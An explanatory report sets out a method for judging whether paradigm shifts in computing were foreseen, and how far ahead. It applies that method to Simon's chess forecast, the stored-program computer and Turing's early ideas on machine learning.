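# Which shifts in computing were foreseen, and how far ahead

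## How to decide whether a shift was foreseen

Since the 1940s, the people who build computing systems have changed their basic method about five times. They first moved programs into the machine's own memory, then began to let programs learn from data, and later used large neural networks for most of that learning. They then built on models already trained on large amounts of text, and most recently they have trained such models to reason at length before answering. A change in the basic method by which most of a field builds its systems is called a paradigm shift. People usually recognise one only afterwards, when they look for someone who predicted it and usually find one. How much credit that person deserves depends on what they wrote, when they wrote it and what else they predicted.

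### The five shifts

Operators of ENIAC, an American electronic computer of 1945, set up each new problem with cables and switches. A stored-program computer instead keeps its program, the list of instructions it follows, in the same rewritable memory as its data. John von Neumann and his colleagues proposed this in 1945 for the EDVAC, ENIAC's planned successor. According to the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm* (2025), the advantage is flexibility, because other programs can move, change or even write a program that is stored as data.

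For a long time afterwards, people wrote most of the rules that machines followed. To build the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, engineers questioned doctors or geologists and wrote down the experts' knowledge as if-then rules. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that these collaborations could take years or even decades, and that the systems became brittle as they grew. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, such as the records of patients with and without pneumonia, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible.

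People still had to choose the features that a machine worked from, so a medical scan went in as a list of features such as "inflammation". A neural network is a model made of many simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, which learn the features themselves. In a vision system, the early layers learn to respond to lines and colours, and the later ones to windows and street signs. Deep learning takes a great deal of compute, which is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. The journal version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* calls advances in parallel hardware critical.

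Each of these networks did one job. Pretraining means training a single large model to predict unlabelled data, typically the next word of a text, and then adapting or prompting it for many jobs. Dhar reports a conjecture that next-word prediction was a lucky choice because it was just hard enough that a model had to learn a lot about the world to do it well.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by rewarding good results instead of showing it the right answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to work through a problem at length before it answers. The first widely used ones appeared in 2024. Dhar's July 2023 history of paradigms lists four, ending with pretraining.

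### What Kuhn meant, and whether engineering has paradigms

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn popularized the modern use of the word "paradigm" with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it broadly to mean everything a scientific community jointly takes for granted, including theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. He also used it more narrowly to mean an exemplar, a piece of work so successful that others model their own on it, as chemists did with Lavoisier's use of the balance. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and it sets the standard for a good solution. Margaret Masterman complained in 1970 that Kuhn had used the word in many different ways, and he tried to clarify his usage in his second edition.

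According to Kuhn, scientists between revolutions solve puzzles within a paradigm and ignore or explain away results that do not fit. They lose confidence in the paradigm only when especially troublesome anomalies accumulate, and a rival may then replace it. Solving puzzles this way requires a commitment to the existing method, which scientific training instils, so we should not expect most of a field to predict that its paradigm will be replaced. Kuhn also denied that any rule determines how much weight an anomaly deserves, so sensible people can disagree about the same evidence during a revolution. Later readers may find the signs obvious, but they already know which anomalies turned out to matter.

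Scholars dispute whether any of this applies to engineering. Kuhn wrote about the natural sciences, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not see the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. The historian Edward Constant nevertheless defined a technological paradigm in 1973 as "an accepted mode of technical operation". Hronszky's *Technological "Paradigms"* finds the borrowing fruitful but lists what it distorts. Manufacturers, customers and government agencies help decide which technology wins, so the community is much more mixed than a scientific one. Technologists work to goals and deadlines and must consider cost. Rival technological paradigms can also compete for years, which Kuhn's account of normal science rules out. *Technological paradigms revisited* (Peine, 2006) defends a narrower borrowing, in which designs have the role that exemplars have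 in science.

Peine's version suits computing best. In *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope treat von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC as an exemplar of this kind, though they add that it became a paradigm only retroactively, as others built on it. Hronszky's point about coexistence matters more for scoring forecasts than whether engineers go through Kuhnian crises. Old methods survive in some niches for decades, so we need a threshold for when a shift has happened, and adoption by most of the field is a reasonable one.

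Constant also noticed that engineers sometimes abandon a technology that still works because a new scientific theory implies that it will fail under more demanding conditions. He called this a presumptive anomaly, an idea with no counterpart in Kuhn. His example was the turbojet. Propeller aircraft were still getting faster when aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would fail near the speed of sound. If computing has had presumptive anomalies, the shifts they prompted were easier to forecast than Kuhn's revolutions, because people at the time could have known about the predicted failure before it happened.

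### Step one: fix what changed

The first step, before reading any forecasts, is to write down in one sentence what the change was. This is harder than it sounds. Haigh and colleagues report that the computing historian Doron Swade asked other historians and pioneers why the stored program was so important. They all agreed that it defined the modern computer, but they all gave different reasons. When a change is defined that loosely, almost anyone who wrote about computers in the 1930s or 1940s can count as a forerunner of some version of it.

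One workable test is to name what builders stopped doing. With the stored program, they stopped setting up each problem by hand. With machine learning they stopped writing the rules, and with deep learning they stopped designing the features. Pretraining let them stop training a new model for every task. Reasoning models fit the test least well, though builders did stop wanting the model's answer straight away.

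### Step two: give the change three dates

The date of first statement is the date of the earliest document that describes the method. The date of first demonstration is the date of the first working system that uses it. The adoption date is the year, or more often the range of years, by which most of the relevant field had switched to it. For the stored-program computer, based on Haigh and colleagues' account, the first statement dates to 1945, the first demonstration to 1948 or 1949 depending on the definition, and adoption to the mid-1950s.

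The dates of a technology's demonstration and adoption help show how hard a forecast was. Someone who wrote between the two dates knew that the technology worked and had to judge only that it would spread, whereas anyone who wrote earlier had to judge that it would work at all.

### Step three: check that it is a forecast

A forecast states that something will happen. Much of what later readers cite as prophecy does something else.

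In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) sort predictions about artificial intelligence by type, and they class a plan as a conditional prediction that it will succeed if somebody decides to carry it out. Von Neumann's report was a plan in that sense. In it he argued for the design of one machine and did not claim that other computers would copy it. Someone who writes a good plan deserves credit for seeing that a method could work, and often for seeing how, but not for foreseeing that the field would follow.

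A proof that something is possible does not imply that anyone will do it, and gives less reason to expect it than a plan would. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem did not establish whether any training procedure would find the right weights, how much data that would take, or whether anyone would try. Proofs of impossibility are much better forecasts, because they imply that the thing will never be done. The political scientist Fred Charles Iklé, writing in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), points out that when Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that the circle cannot be squared, he was in effect predicting that nobody ever would square it.

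Iklé separates predictions that guide action from those made for entertainment or for what he calls spiritual edification, whose accuracy hardly matters. He admits that the categories overlap. For example, H. G. Wells wrote a novel in 1914 in which nations use "atomic bombs" in a war in the 1950s. Iklé traces the idea to a popular science book by Frederick Soddy, which suggested only that people would one day unlock the energy in uranium; Wells added the war. A grader can score the novel, but only after separating the forecast from the story and identifying which part of the forecast was Wells's own.

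The wording also has to be precise enough to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or billions. A grader can still score a vague forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. Otherwise it belongs under "undecidable", as many do. Even though Ray Kurzweil likes to attach dates to his claims, the assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil* found slightly more than 10% of his predictions undecidable.

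Armstrong and Sotala recommend reducing a vague statement to the part that can be checked. They warn against doing this to strengthen an argument you like or weaken one you dislike. Finding the original statement also helps. Muehlhauser (2016) did this for the best-known early predictions about artificial intelligence, and found that Marvin Minsky had vehemently denied the most notorious line that a magazine attributed to him.

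### Step four: grade what the forecaster got right

A forecast can be right in five respects, and each needs its own evidence. The table illustrates each one with an invented sentence that someone forecasting deep learning might have written in, say, 1995.

| Grade | What the forecaster got right | An example for deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The method can work | "A network of many layers can learn to recognise objects in photographs." |
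| Direction | The field will move towards it | "Vision researchers will give up designing features by hand." |
| Mechanism | What will make it work | "Huge labelled collections of pictures and parallel processors will make the difference." |
| Date | When it will happen | "Most of the field will have switched by 2015." |
| Consequences | What will follow from it | "The same method will take over speech recognition and translation." |

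A forecast can miss a low grade and still meet a higher one. In the same 1967 volume as Iklé, the sociologist Daniel Bell expected a national "computer-utility system" by the end of the century, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central computers for library services, retail ordering and billing. He predicted the consequences well but was off by several orders of magnitude on the number of terminals. Whether he got the mechanism right depends on whether a modern data centre counts as a giant central computer, which is arguable.

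Old forecasts almost never include a probability, which limits what grading them can show. Muehlhauser observes that someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%.

### Step five: compute the lead time

Lead time is the number of years between a forecast and the shift it describes, measured both to the shift's first demonstration and to its adoption. When the adoption date is a range, the lead time to adoption is also a range. A correct forecast of the stored-program computer made in 1940 would have a lead time of eight or nine years to demonstration and about fifteen years to adoption.

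Lead time measures how early a forecast was, not how good it was. A forecast can even look farsighted because its date was wrong. If someone expects a breakthrough next year and it takes forty years, the lead time is forty years. Therefore, if the forecaster gave a date, it has to appear beside the lead time.

### Step six: record who said it, and what else they said

Builders, outsiders and majorities base their forecasts on different evidence. A builder has seen what works in the laboratory, has reasons to be hopeful in public, and may be able to make the forecast come true. Iklé discusses this last effect as the self-fulfilling prediction. He also observes that people tend to talk about their projects before they carry them out, so part of forecasting human action is listening to them. A builder's forecast about their own method is therefore partly an announcement, unlike an outsider's,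 though the outsider usually knows less. If most of a field expected a shift, the evidence for it must have been public and persuasive, and Kuhn's work suggests this would be rare.

The last step is to look for the same person's other forecasts, especially the ones that failed. Graders often skip this step because it is tedious, but it changes verdicts more than any other.

### Simon's chess forecast

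On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The talk was joint work with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts.

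Simon had some evidence, though he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that proved mathematical theorems using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that narrow a search. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level.

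In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Even here the grader first has to decide how to read Simon's prediction, because Kasparov's title was not at stake and no computer has ever held it. Simon had allowed for the rules keeping a computer from the title, so "a computer beats the best human player in a match" is a fair reading that neither helps nor hurts him.

Simon was therefore right about possibility, against informed opinion. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection from someone who had read the reports on the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". (The same recollection misdates the speech to 1956, the kind of small error that can make lead times inaccurate.) Simon was also right about direction, since chess programs kept improving until they surpassed the best human players.

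He predicted it would take ten years and it took forty, so the lead time to first demonstration is forty years. Lead time to adoption does not apply, because the event was a single match.

Simon did poorly on mechanism. He expected success to come from heuristics that imitated human thought. Deep Blue contained a good deal of chess knowledge, but it won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, with computing power that nobody had in 1957. Simon did worse on consequences. In the same speech he expected the range of problems open to machines to become as wide as the human mind's "in a visible future", but Deep Blue could only play chess. Muehlhauser's 2016 study quotes a later account of the young researchers of that time, who believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour.

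Simon, a builder, made three other forecasts that evening with the same ten-year limit. The first was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A program did settle an open question in algebra, the Robbins conjecture, but in 1996, almost thirty years past the deadline. The second was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This is nearly impossible to judge, since Simon did not say which critics or how much value, and a competent judge had already told him that the ILLIAC computer's music was interesting. The third was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Psychologists did take up computer models, but most of their theories are not programs. So by November 1967 three of Simon's four forecasts had failed, and a lenient judge might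 have accepted the one about music.

In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon 1998, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position. His view is defensible if predictions are graded only on whether they proved possible, but not if their dates count too. This is a good reason to grade possibility and timing separately, and to have someone other than the forecaster do the grading. *Assessing Kurzweil* similarly found Kurzweil to be an acceptable forecaster but very poor at self-assessment.

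### Why one hit proves little

If someone makes 20 independent forecasts, each with a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one comes true is therefore about 64%. Out of a hundred people who made such forecasts, about 64 would get at least one right by chance. Quoting only the successful forecasts therefore makes foresight look more common than it was.

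Once the misses are counted, the same arithmetic can help separate skill from luck. A person who makes 20 such forecasts should get one right on average by luck alone. The chance of getting three or more right is about 8%, and the chance of four or more is less than 2%, so a grader should start to take notice at four. This calculation assumes the forecasts are independent, and often they aren't. Twenty predictions that all depend on computers getting cheaper will tend to come true or fail together, so they should count as closer to one prediction than to twenty.

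Real forecasts do not come with a baseline probability, such as 5%. Muehlhauser lists this among the main reasons he could learn so little from old forecasting exercises, because without a baseline nobody can tell a hard forecast from an easy one. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed the records of science-fiction writers on his site Cold Takes, also found no clear numerical benchmark and instead judged how hard each prediction had seemed. That judgement is unreliable, because once something has happened it seems to have been likely all along.

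People also tend to forget predictions that failed. Bell complained about this in 1967, giving the example of a daily newspaper that was supposed to come out of the television set by facsimile. Sceptics can create the opposite bias by quoting only the worst predictions. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting, on either side, consist of such hand-picked examples.

Choosing forecasters before looking at their results avoids selecting them for their successes. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* describes how Luu, a software engineer, took his from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He lost some cases this way, including John Naisbitt's forecasts, which *futurist predictions* sets aside as too vague to score. The method only partly works for paradigm shifts, because anyone who starts from deep learning and searches backwards for the person who predicted it has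 already selected a hit. The best available correction is to search just as hard for that person's other predictions, and for shifts that equally qualified people expected but that never happened.

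## Stored-program computers, 1936 to 1949

At least five people have a claim to have foreseen the stored-program computer, and historians still argue about who thought of it first and how to define the idea.

### Three changes in one design

Von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC contained many new ideas, which later writers lumped together as "the stored-program concept". Haigh and colleagues divide them into three clusters. One of these, which they call the modern code paradigm, concerns how people write programs. A program is a single sequence of coded instructions in numbered memory locations. Each instruction names one simple operation and, usually, the location of the number it works on. The machine automatically carries out the instructions in order unless one of them sends it to another point in the sequence. A running program can also change the location that an instruction refers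 to, so a few instructions can work through a long table.

The von Neumann architecture is a layout in which memory, control and arithmetic are separate units and the machine does one thing at a time. The EDVAC hardware paradigm covers the machine's parts: electronic circuits throughout, binary numbers, a large fast memory and as little duplicate equipment as possible.

Builders in the 1940s could adopt the EDVAC design's code, architecture or hardware without taking all three. A British machine called the ARC combined the code and the architecture with old-fashioned relays, which are electromagnetic switches. In early 1948 a team working with von Neumann converted ENIAC to run the new kind of code on its old hardware. By the mid-1950s computers normally had all three. Transistors and magnetic-core memories soon made the EDVAC's hardware obsolete, but processors still run the kind of code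 introduced in 1945. This report therefore defines the shift, for scoring, as the move of programs into fast, rewritable memory.

Nobody could have read *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (von Neumann, 1945) as a definition of the shift to stored-program computers. Von Neumann did not use the word "program" in it, and wrote only that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". His design let programs overwrite only the address in an instruction, and it had no conditional jump instruction. Later builders removed the restriction and added the jump. The report became a model for the field only as they decided which parts to copy. Haigh and colleagues found no use of the phrase "stored program" before 1949, when it was used inside IBM.

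Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, defend the older phrase "stored program" and object that the new vocabulary gives von Neumann the central role. They prefer to distinguish machines that can only read their stored instructions, machines that could alter them, and machines that do alter them. They also propose that historians should never credit a document with an idea it does not mention, however small the step to that idea seems now. Following this rule lowers several of the grades below.

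The dates of first demonstration come from two British machines. The Manchester Baby ran its first program on 21 June 1948. It had 32 words of memory, was built mainly to test a new memory device, and never did any useful work. EDSAC, at Cambridge, ran its first programs on 6 May 1949 and stayed in service until 1958. The converted ENIAC had run a complex program from stored instructions before the Baby did, but it could not rewrite those instructions. Counting it would shorten the lead times by only a few months.

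### Babbage and Lovelace

From the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that nobody built. Its design separated a "store" for numbers from a "mill" for arithmetic, which anticipated part of von Neumann's layout by a century. But the instructions stayed on punched cards, and Copeland and Sommaruga conclude that Babbage did not have the idea of the stored program.

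In her 1840s notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, Ada Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Paul Ceruzzi argues in *To the First Generation* (1983) that she was literally correct, since a computer does only what its program specifies. He adds that an electronic machine able to modify its own instructions can take so many paths that nobody could trace them, so in practice it can surprise its programmer. Babbage and Lovelace foresaw general-purpose computing, which is a different forecast from that of the stored-program computer.

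### Was Turing's paper a forecast?

In 1936 the Cambridge mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any formula of a standard logical system, whether the formula was provable. To show that no such procedure exists, he had to define a mechanical procedure exactly, and he did so by describing an imaginary machine. The machine reads one square of a paper tape at a time. Depending on the symbol there and its own current state, it writes or erases a symbol, moves the tape one square and goes into a new state.

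A machine of this kind does one job, set by its table of rules. Turing then showed how to write any such table as a string of symbols on the tape. He described a single universal machine that reads this string and does what the original machine would do. The instructions sit on the same tape as the data, and the universal machine uses the same operations on both. It also puts temporary marks among the instructions to keep its place. Turing had therefore described the logic of the stored program twelve years before the Baby ran one.

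But Turing described his machine in order to prove a theorem. The evidence that he also wanted to build it comes from Max Newman, whose lectures had introduced him to the problem. Newman recalled that Turing was interested in building one "right from the start". Thomas Haigh has questioned this because Newman was speaking long after real computers existed. Copeland and Sommaruga reply that Newman had made the same point in Turing's obituary in 1954, and that he was unusually well placed to know because he later founded the laboratory where the Baby ran. Newman seems a good witness, but wanting to build a machine is at most the beginning of a plan. Turing thought relays were inadequate, and he knew of no suitable technology until 1944, when he saw Colossus, the electronic code-breaking machine at Bletchley Park.

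A proof that a machine is universal is little evidence that it could work as a general-purpose computer in practice. In the 1990s Raúl Rojas proved that the Z3, a German relay computer from 1941, was universal in principle. His proof required the whole program to be on one enormous loop of punched tape, and he admitted that the mechanical difficulties were probably unsolvable.

The evidence that Turing's paper influenced the builders is mixed. John Womersley, who later hired Turing to design a computer, read it soon after publication and thought of building a relay version. Von Neumann knew it by 1945 and later gave it to his engineers at Princeton. But Ceruzzi reports that speakers at the post-war computer conferences almost never cited Turing, and few people there knew who he was. The paper may have helped to bring about the shift, but it did not predict it. Like Cybenko's theorem on neural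 networks, it showed only that something was possible.

### Zuse had the idea and dropped it

Konrad Zuse, a Berlin engineer, applied for a patent on an automatic calculator in April 1936. Near the end of a list of possible refinements, he noted in two sentences that the machine could also store its "calculating plan", but he did not say where or how. In a notebook in June 1938, he worked out on paper how to put the plan into the same kind of relay memory as the numbers, then merged the two memories into one. He also sketched, in two diagrams and fourteen words, "living plans" in which results could affect the course of the calculation.

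Zuse then abandoned the idea of storing instructions in memory. His Z3, the first working general-purpose program-controlled computer, read its instructions from punched tape, and his 1941 patent application does not mention storing them. Copeland and Sommaruga suggest he dropped the idea because a tape reader could keep up with the Z3, which performed about one operation a second, and because stored instructions would have used up some of its 64 memory cells. Zuse gave another reason much later, saying that letting results feed back into the program had seemed like "making a contract with the devil".

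The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote that Zuse's 1936 patent application described a von Neumann architecture with the program in modifiable storage. Copeland and Sommaruga, who examined the documents, call this "immensely misleading", and by their criterion it is. Zuse can be credited with foreseeing the possibility of a stored-program computer and, in 1938, a little of the mechanism. His case also shows that the idea alone was of little use in a slow machine.

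### Why electronic speed changed the problem

Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania. It calculated with vacuum tubes, which switch much faster than relays because they have no moving parts. Programs on tape were quick to change, but a tape reader could not have supplied instructions fast enough for ENIAC. The machine relied instead on cables and switches, and setting up a program could take as long as three weeks. A fast rewritable memory would have let designers change programs quickly and still supply instructions fast enough.

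ENIAC had very little writable memory. About 11,000 of its nearly 18,000 tubes were used to store 200 decimal digits, or twenty ten-digit numbers, at 55 tubes per digit. Eckert estimated in 1946 that the cables, switches and lookup tables held the equivalent of about 7,000 more digits. Moving all of that into tubes at the same rate would have taken about 385,000 more of them, and tubes were bulky, unreliable and a fire risk.

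The mercury delay line removed the obstacle. Eckert had worked with the device on radar, where it helped cancel unwanted echoes. To store a number, a circuit turns a train of electrical pulses into sound pulses at one end of a tube of mercury. Sound crosses mercury far more slowly than electricity crosses a wire, so the tube can hold many pulses at once. At the far end, the circuit turns them back into electrical pulses, restores their strength and sends them round again. The digits circulate for as long as needed, and only the circuits at the ends require vacuum tubes.

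Mercury delay lines let the EDVAC's designers plan to store about a thousand numbers, instead of the twenty that ENIAC could hold. Digits came out of the mercury one after another, so one central adder could process them in turn, whereas each of ENIAC's storage units had its own adding circuits. EDSAC, which also used mercury delay lines, needed about 3,000 tubes in total.

Eckert explained the rest of the reasoning in a 1946 lecture. Once a large, cheap memory existed, there was no reason to keep programs anywhere else. Some problems need long programs and others need a lot of data, so a shared memory also meant the designer didn't have to guess how much space to set aside for each.

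Von Neumann had made the argument about speed in more general terms in 1945. He noted that all existing machines kept their instructions and most of their data on cards or tape, and wrote that without a large internal memory "a really high speed device would be very limited in its usefulness". This comes close to what Constant called a presumptive anomaly. Tape-controlled machines were working well at the time. Invention & Technology's *Father Of The Computer Age* describes how the Harvard Mark I, a tape-controlled relay computer, ran almost continuously in 1944 and 1945, and its backlog of work led the Navy to order a second machine. Yet anyone who compared the speed of a tape reader with that of a vacuum tube could work out that tape control would fail in an electronic computer, without the new scientific theory that Constant's propeller case required.

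### Eckert, von Neumann and the credit for the EDVAC

Eckert wrote about storing programs in a machine's memory in January 1944, before von Neumann arrived. His short typed note described an improved desk calculator whose memory would consist of disks turning on a shaft. Some disks would have permanent patterns engraved on their edges, while others, made of a magnetic alloy, could be written and erased at high speed. He proposed keeping numbers on the alloy disks and wrote that programs could go on either kind. A program on an alloy disk would have been rewritable, although Eckert did not mention altering it. He soon abandoned disks in favor of mercury delay lines.

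Von Neumann heard about ENIAC by chance in the summer of 1944, while waiting for a train. He joined the discussions at Pennsylvania and wrote up the EDVAC design in the spring of 1945. His colleague Herman Goldstine circulated the draft in the United States and Britain with only von Neumann's name on it. According to William Aspray's introduction to a reprint of the report, Goldstine did this without von Neumann's knowledge. But von Neumann defended the distribution in 1947 as "perfectly proper". Eckert and Mauchly were furious. They lost credit, and they also lost the patent claim they filed in 1947, because a federal court later ruled that circulating the report had made the ideas public.

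Arthur Burks, who worked with both sides, credited Eckert and Mauchly with inventing a memory large enough to hold the program as well as the data. He credited von Neumann with creating the first modern set of instruction codes and working out the logical design of a machine to execute them. Eckert therefore gets credit for foreseeing that a stored-program computer was possible and part of how it would work, and von Neumann for foreseeing both in much more detail. Von Neumann foresaw less about the consequences. In his EDVAC report, he presented the machine as a very fast calculator, said little about programming, and did not predict that by the mid-1950s programmers would be leaving much of the work of writing machine code to the computer itself.

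### Turing's second attempt

Turing read von Neumann's *First Draft* and, by the end of 1945, had finished his own proposal for the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. His proposal was more concrete, with detailed hardware specifications and sample programs. Turing wanted speed above all, so he spread arithmetic and logic around the memory instead of putting them in one central unit, as von Neumann had. The pilot version, which ran in 1950, used only about 800 tubes and could multiply roughly twenty times as fast as its closest competitor. Most builders still preferred von Neumann's simpler layout.

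Turing's proposal was a poor guide to what computers would look like inside, but he understood better than von Neumann what they would be for. He listed jigsaw puzzles and chess among the ACE's possible tasks. He expected programs to work on other programs, and he saw no danger of programming becoming drudgery because "any processes that are quite mechanical may be turned over to the machine itself". At a Harvard conference in January 1947 he described his laboratory's aim as getting one machine to do "all kinds of different things simply by programming". (He also imagined machines that would change their own instructions with experience, an early idea of machine learning.)

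Zuse reached a similar view of automatic programming on his own. In 1945, while hiding in a Bavarian village with his latest computer, he wrote a long manuscript that discussed the "calculating of calculating plans". He envisioned a second machine that would prepare programs for the first. Compilers, which translate a programmer's notation into machine code, appeared in the 1950s, so both men anticipated them by several years.

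The table gives lead times to the nearest half-year. Adoption, in the mid-1950s, came about six years after EDSAC.

| Document | What its author got right | Years to the Baby | Years to EDSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's paper, 1936 | Possibility | 12 | 13 |
| Zuse's patent application, April 1936 | Possibility, very briefly | 12 | 13 |
| Zuse's notebook, June 1938 | Possibility, a little of the mechanism | 10 | 11 |
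| Eckert's memorandum, January 1944 | Possibility, part of the mechanism | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| *First Draft*, June 1945 | Possibility, mechanism | 3 | 4 |
| ACE proposal, end of 1945 | Possibility, mechanism, consequences | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The people with the longest lead times said the least about how to build a stored-program computer. By the time anyone could describe a workable mechanism, a working machine was at most five and a half years away. The table gives no grades for date or direction because its entries are proofs, notes and designs rather than forecasts.

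It was not clear that the rest of the field would follow. In 1945 groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and IBM were still planning large machines with relay memories and tape control. Maurice Wilkes, who built EDSAC, remembered "powerful voices" objecting that it was against nature to mix instructions and numbers in one memory.

### Hartree's forecast

In a 1949 book, the British mathematician Douglas Hartree predicted that future machines would be smaller, simpler, faster and easier to program, with thousands of tubes or relays instead of tens of thousands. He grouped three very large machines, ENIAC, the Harvard Mark I and IBM's SSEC, as a first stage of development, and judged it "very improbable that any of them will be duplicated".

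Hartree was right on nearly every point. As Haigh and colleagues note, only the computers of SAGE, the American air-defence system of the 1950s, ever used more tubes than ENIAC. His forecast came about six years before adoption, but it was fairly easy to make by then. The Baby had already run, and Hartree knew of the machines under construction and could count their tubes.

### How many computers would anyone want?

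People who knew the new machines well could still misjudge the demand for them, but a famous remark by Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, should not count as a failed forecast of national demand. He supposedly said that a few computers, from two or three up to a dozen depending on the version, would satisfy the whole United States or the whole world. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken did once say that one or two would be enough. However, he was talking about one special kind of use, not everything the country might want to compute. Cohen concludes that the remark was less wrong than it sounds.

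The other famous remark, that the world market would support about five computers, is usually attributed to Thomas J. Watson Sr., the head of IBM, but there is no good evidence that he said it. Chuck (2010), a contributor to a mailing list on old computers, quotes a document from IBM's archives containing a denial and a possible source for the remark. At the stockholders' meeting in April 1953, Watson's son, Thomas J. Watson Jr., described a sales tour for the IBM 701, a scientific computer that IBM had begun as a "Defense Calculator" during the Korean War. IBM had shown a paper plan for the machine to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and received 18.

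Five was therefore an estimate of sales from one trip, for a machine that did not yet exist and would rent for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The estimate was too low by a factor of 3.6, though that factor is slightly uncertain because Watson Jr. was speaking to stockholders and later remembered 11 firm orders and 10 possible ones.

IBM made a much larger forecasting error with its next model, the 650. The Computer History Museum reports that the company forecast sales of 50 and produced nearly 2,000, about forty times as many. The 650 rented for less than $4,000 a month, at most a third of the 701's price, so customers who could not have afforded the 701 could rent it.

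## Machine learning, 1947 to the 1990s

Turing saw that a machine that could change its own stored program might learn by doing so. Between 1947 and 1952, he argued that people should teach intelligent machines instead of writing out everything the machines should do. But most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers kept writing rules by hand for another forty years.

### When researchers stopped writing the rules

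For scoring, the shift to machine learning is the move from hand-written rules to behaviour fitted to examples or rewards. Using probabilities alone does not count. In 1988 Judea Pearl published an influential book on networks that update degrees of belief with new evidence, but Thomas Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (*Communications of the ACM*) that Pearl imagined human experts would define how the beliefs in a network were related.

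Speech recognition was the first area to shift from hand-written rules to statistical methods. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes two contests, in 1987 and 1988, in which a statistical system trained on data beat a rule-based one. According to Haigh, statistical methods had also displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) by about 1992. It therefore seems fair to date the shift in speech recognition to between 1988 and 1992.

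IBM had striking results with statistical machine translation in the late 1980s. Other researchers adopted statistical methods during the 1990s, but commercial translation services kept hand-written rules into the 2000s. In vision, Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, and by 1996 commercial check-reading machines used its system. Recognising objects in photographs took longer, so a reasonable range for the shift in vision is 1996 to about 2005.

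These dates apply to research on language and perception. Most ordinary software still consists of handwritten rules. In the 1990s, companies renamed the rules in expert systems "business logic" and kept using them.

### Turing's lecture and his unpublished report

In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) calls Turing's February 1947 talk the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," Turing said. He asked his audience to imagine a machine whose instructions could modify themselves. The instructions might eventually change beyond recognition while the machine still did useful calculations, perhaps more efficiently than before. He compared such a machine to a pupil who ends up contributing more than his teacher taught him.

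He admitted that letting a machine alter its own instructions "does not get us very far". An example that Max Newman gave in a 1952 radio discussion with Turing helps to explain why. A program tries a random first move in a chess problem and works out the consequences. If the move forces checkmate, the program replaces the instruction to choose at random with an instruction to play that move. It then solves the same problem immediately but is no better at any other. A useful learning machine has to generalise, and self-modifying code does not provide a way to do that.

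Later in 1947 Turing took a year's leave from the National Physical Laboratory, partly to find out whether a machine could learn by experience. His report, *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), described networks of simple artificial neurons connected largely at random. Each neuron had two inputs and put out a 0 only if both inputs were 1. Every connection ran through a switch that either reversed the signal or always put out a 1, which blocked the signal. By changing the switches, a teacher could cut some connections and open others until the network did something useful, a process Turing called "appropriate interference, mimicking education".

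Turing had only pencil and paper to test the idea. The laboratory's director dismissed his report as a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it. Two researchers at MIT ran the first computer simulations of neural networks in 1954 without knowing of his work. The report is good evidence of what Turing foresaw, but it can't have done much to bring the shift about.

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

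*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gave a practical argument for machine learning. It introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought a machine would need at most about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play the game well. By his figures, that was half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using.

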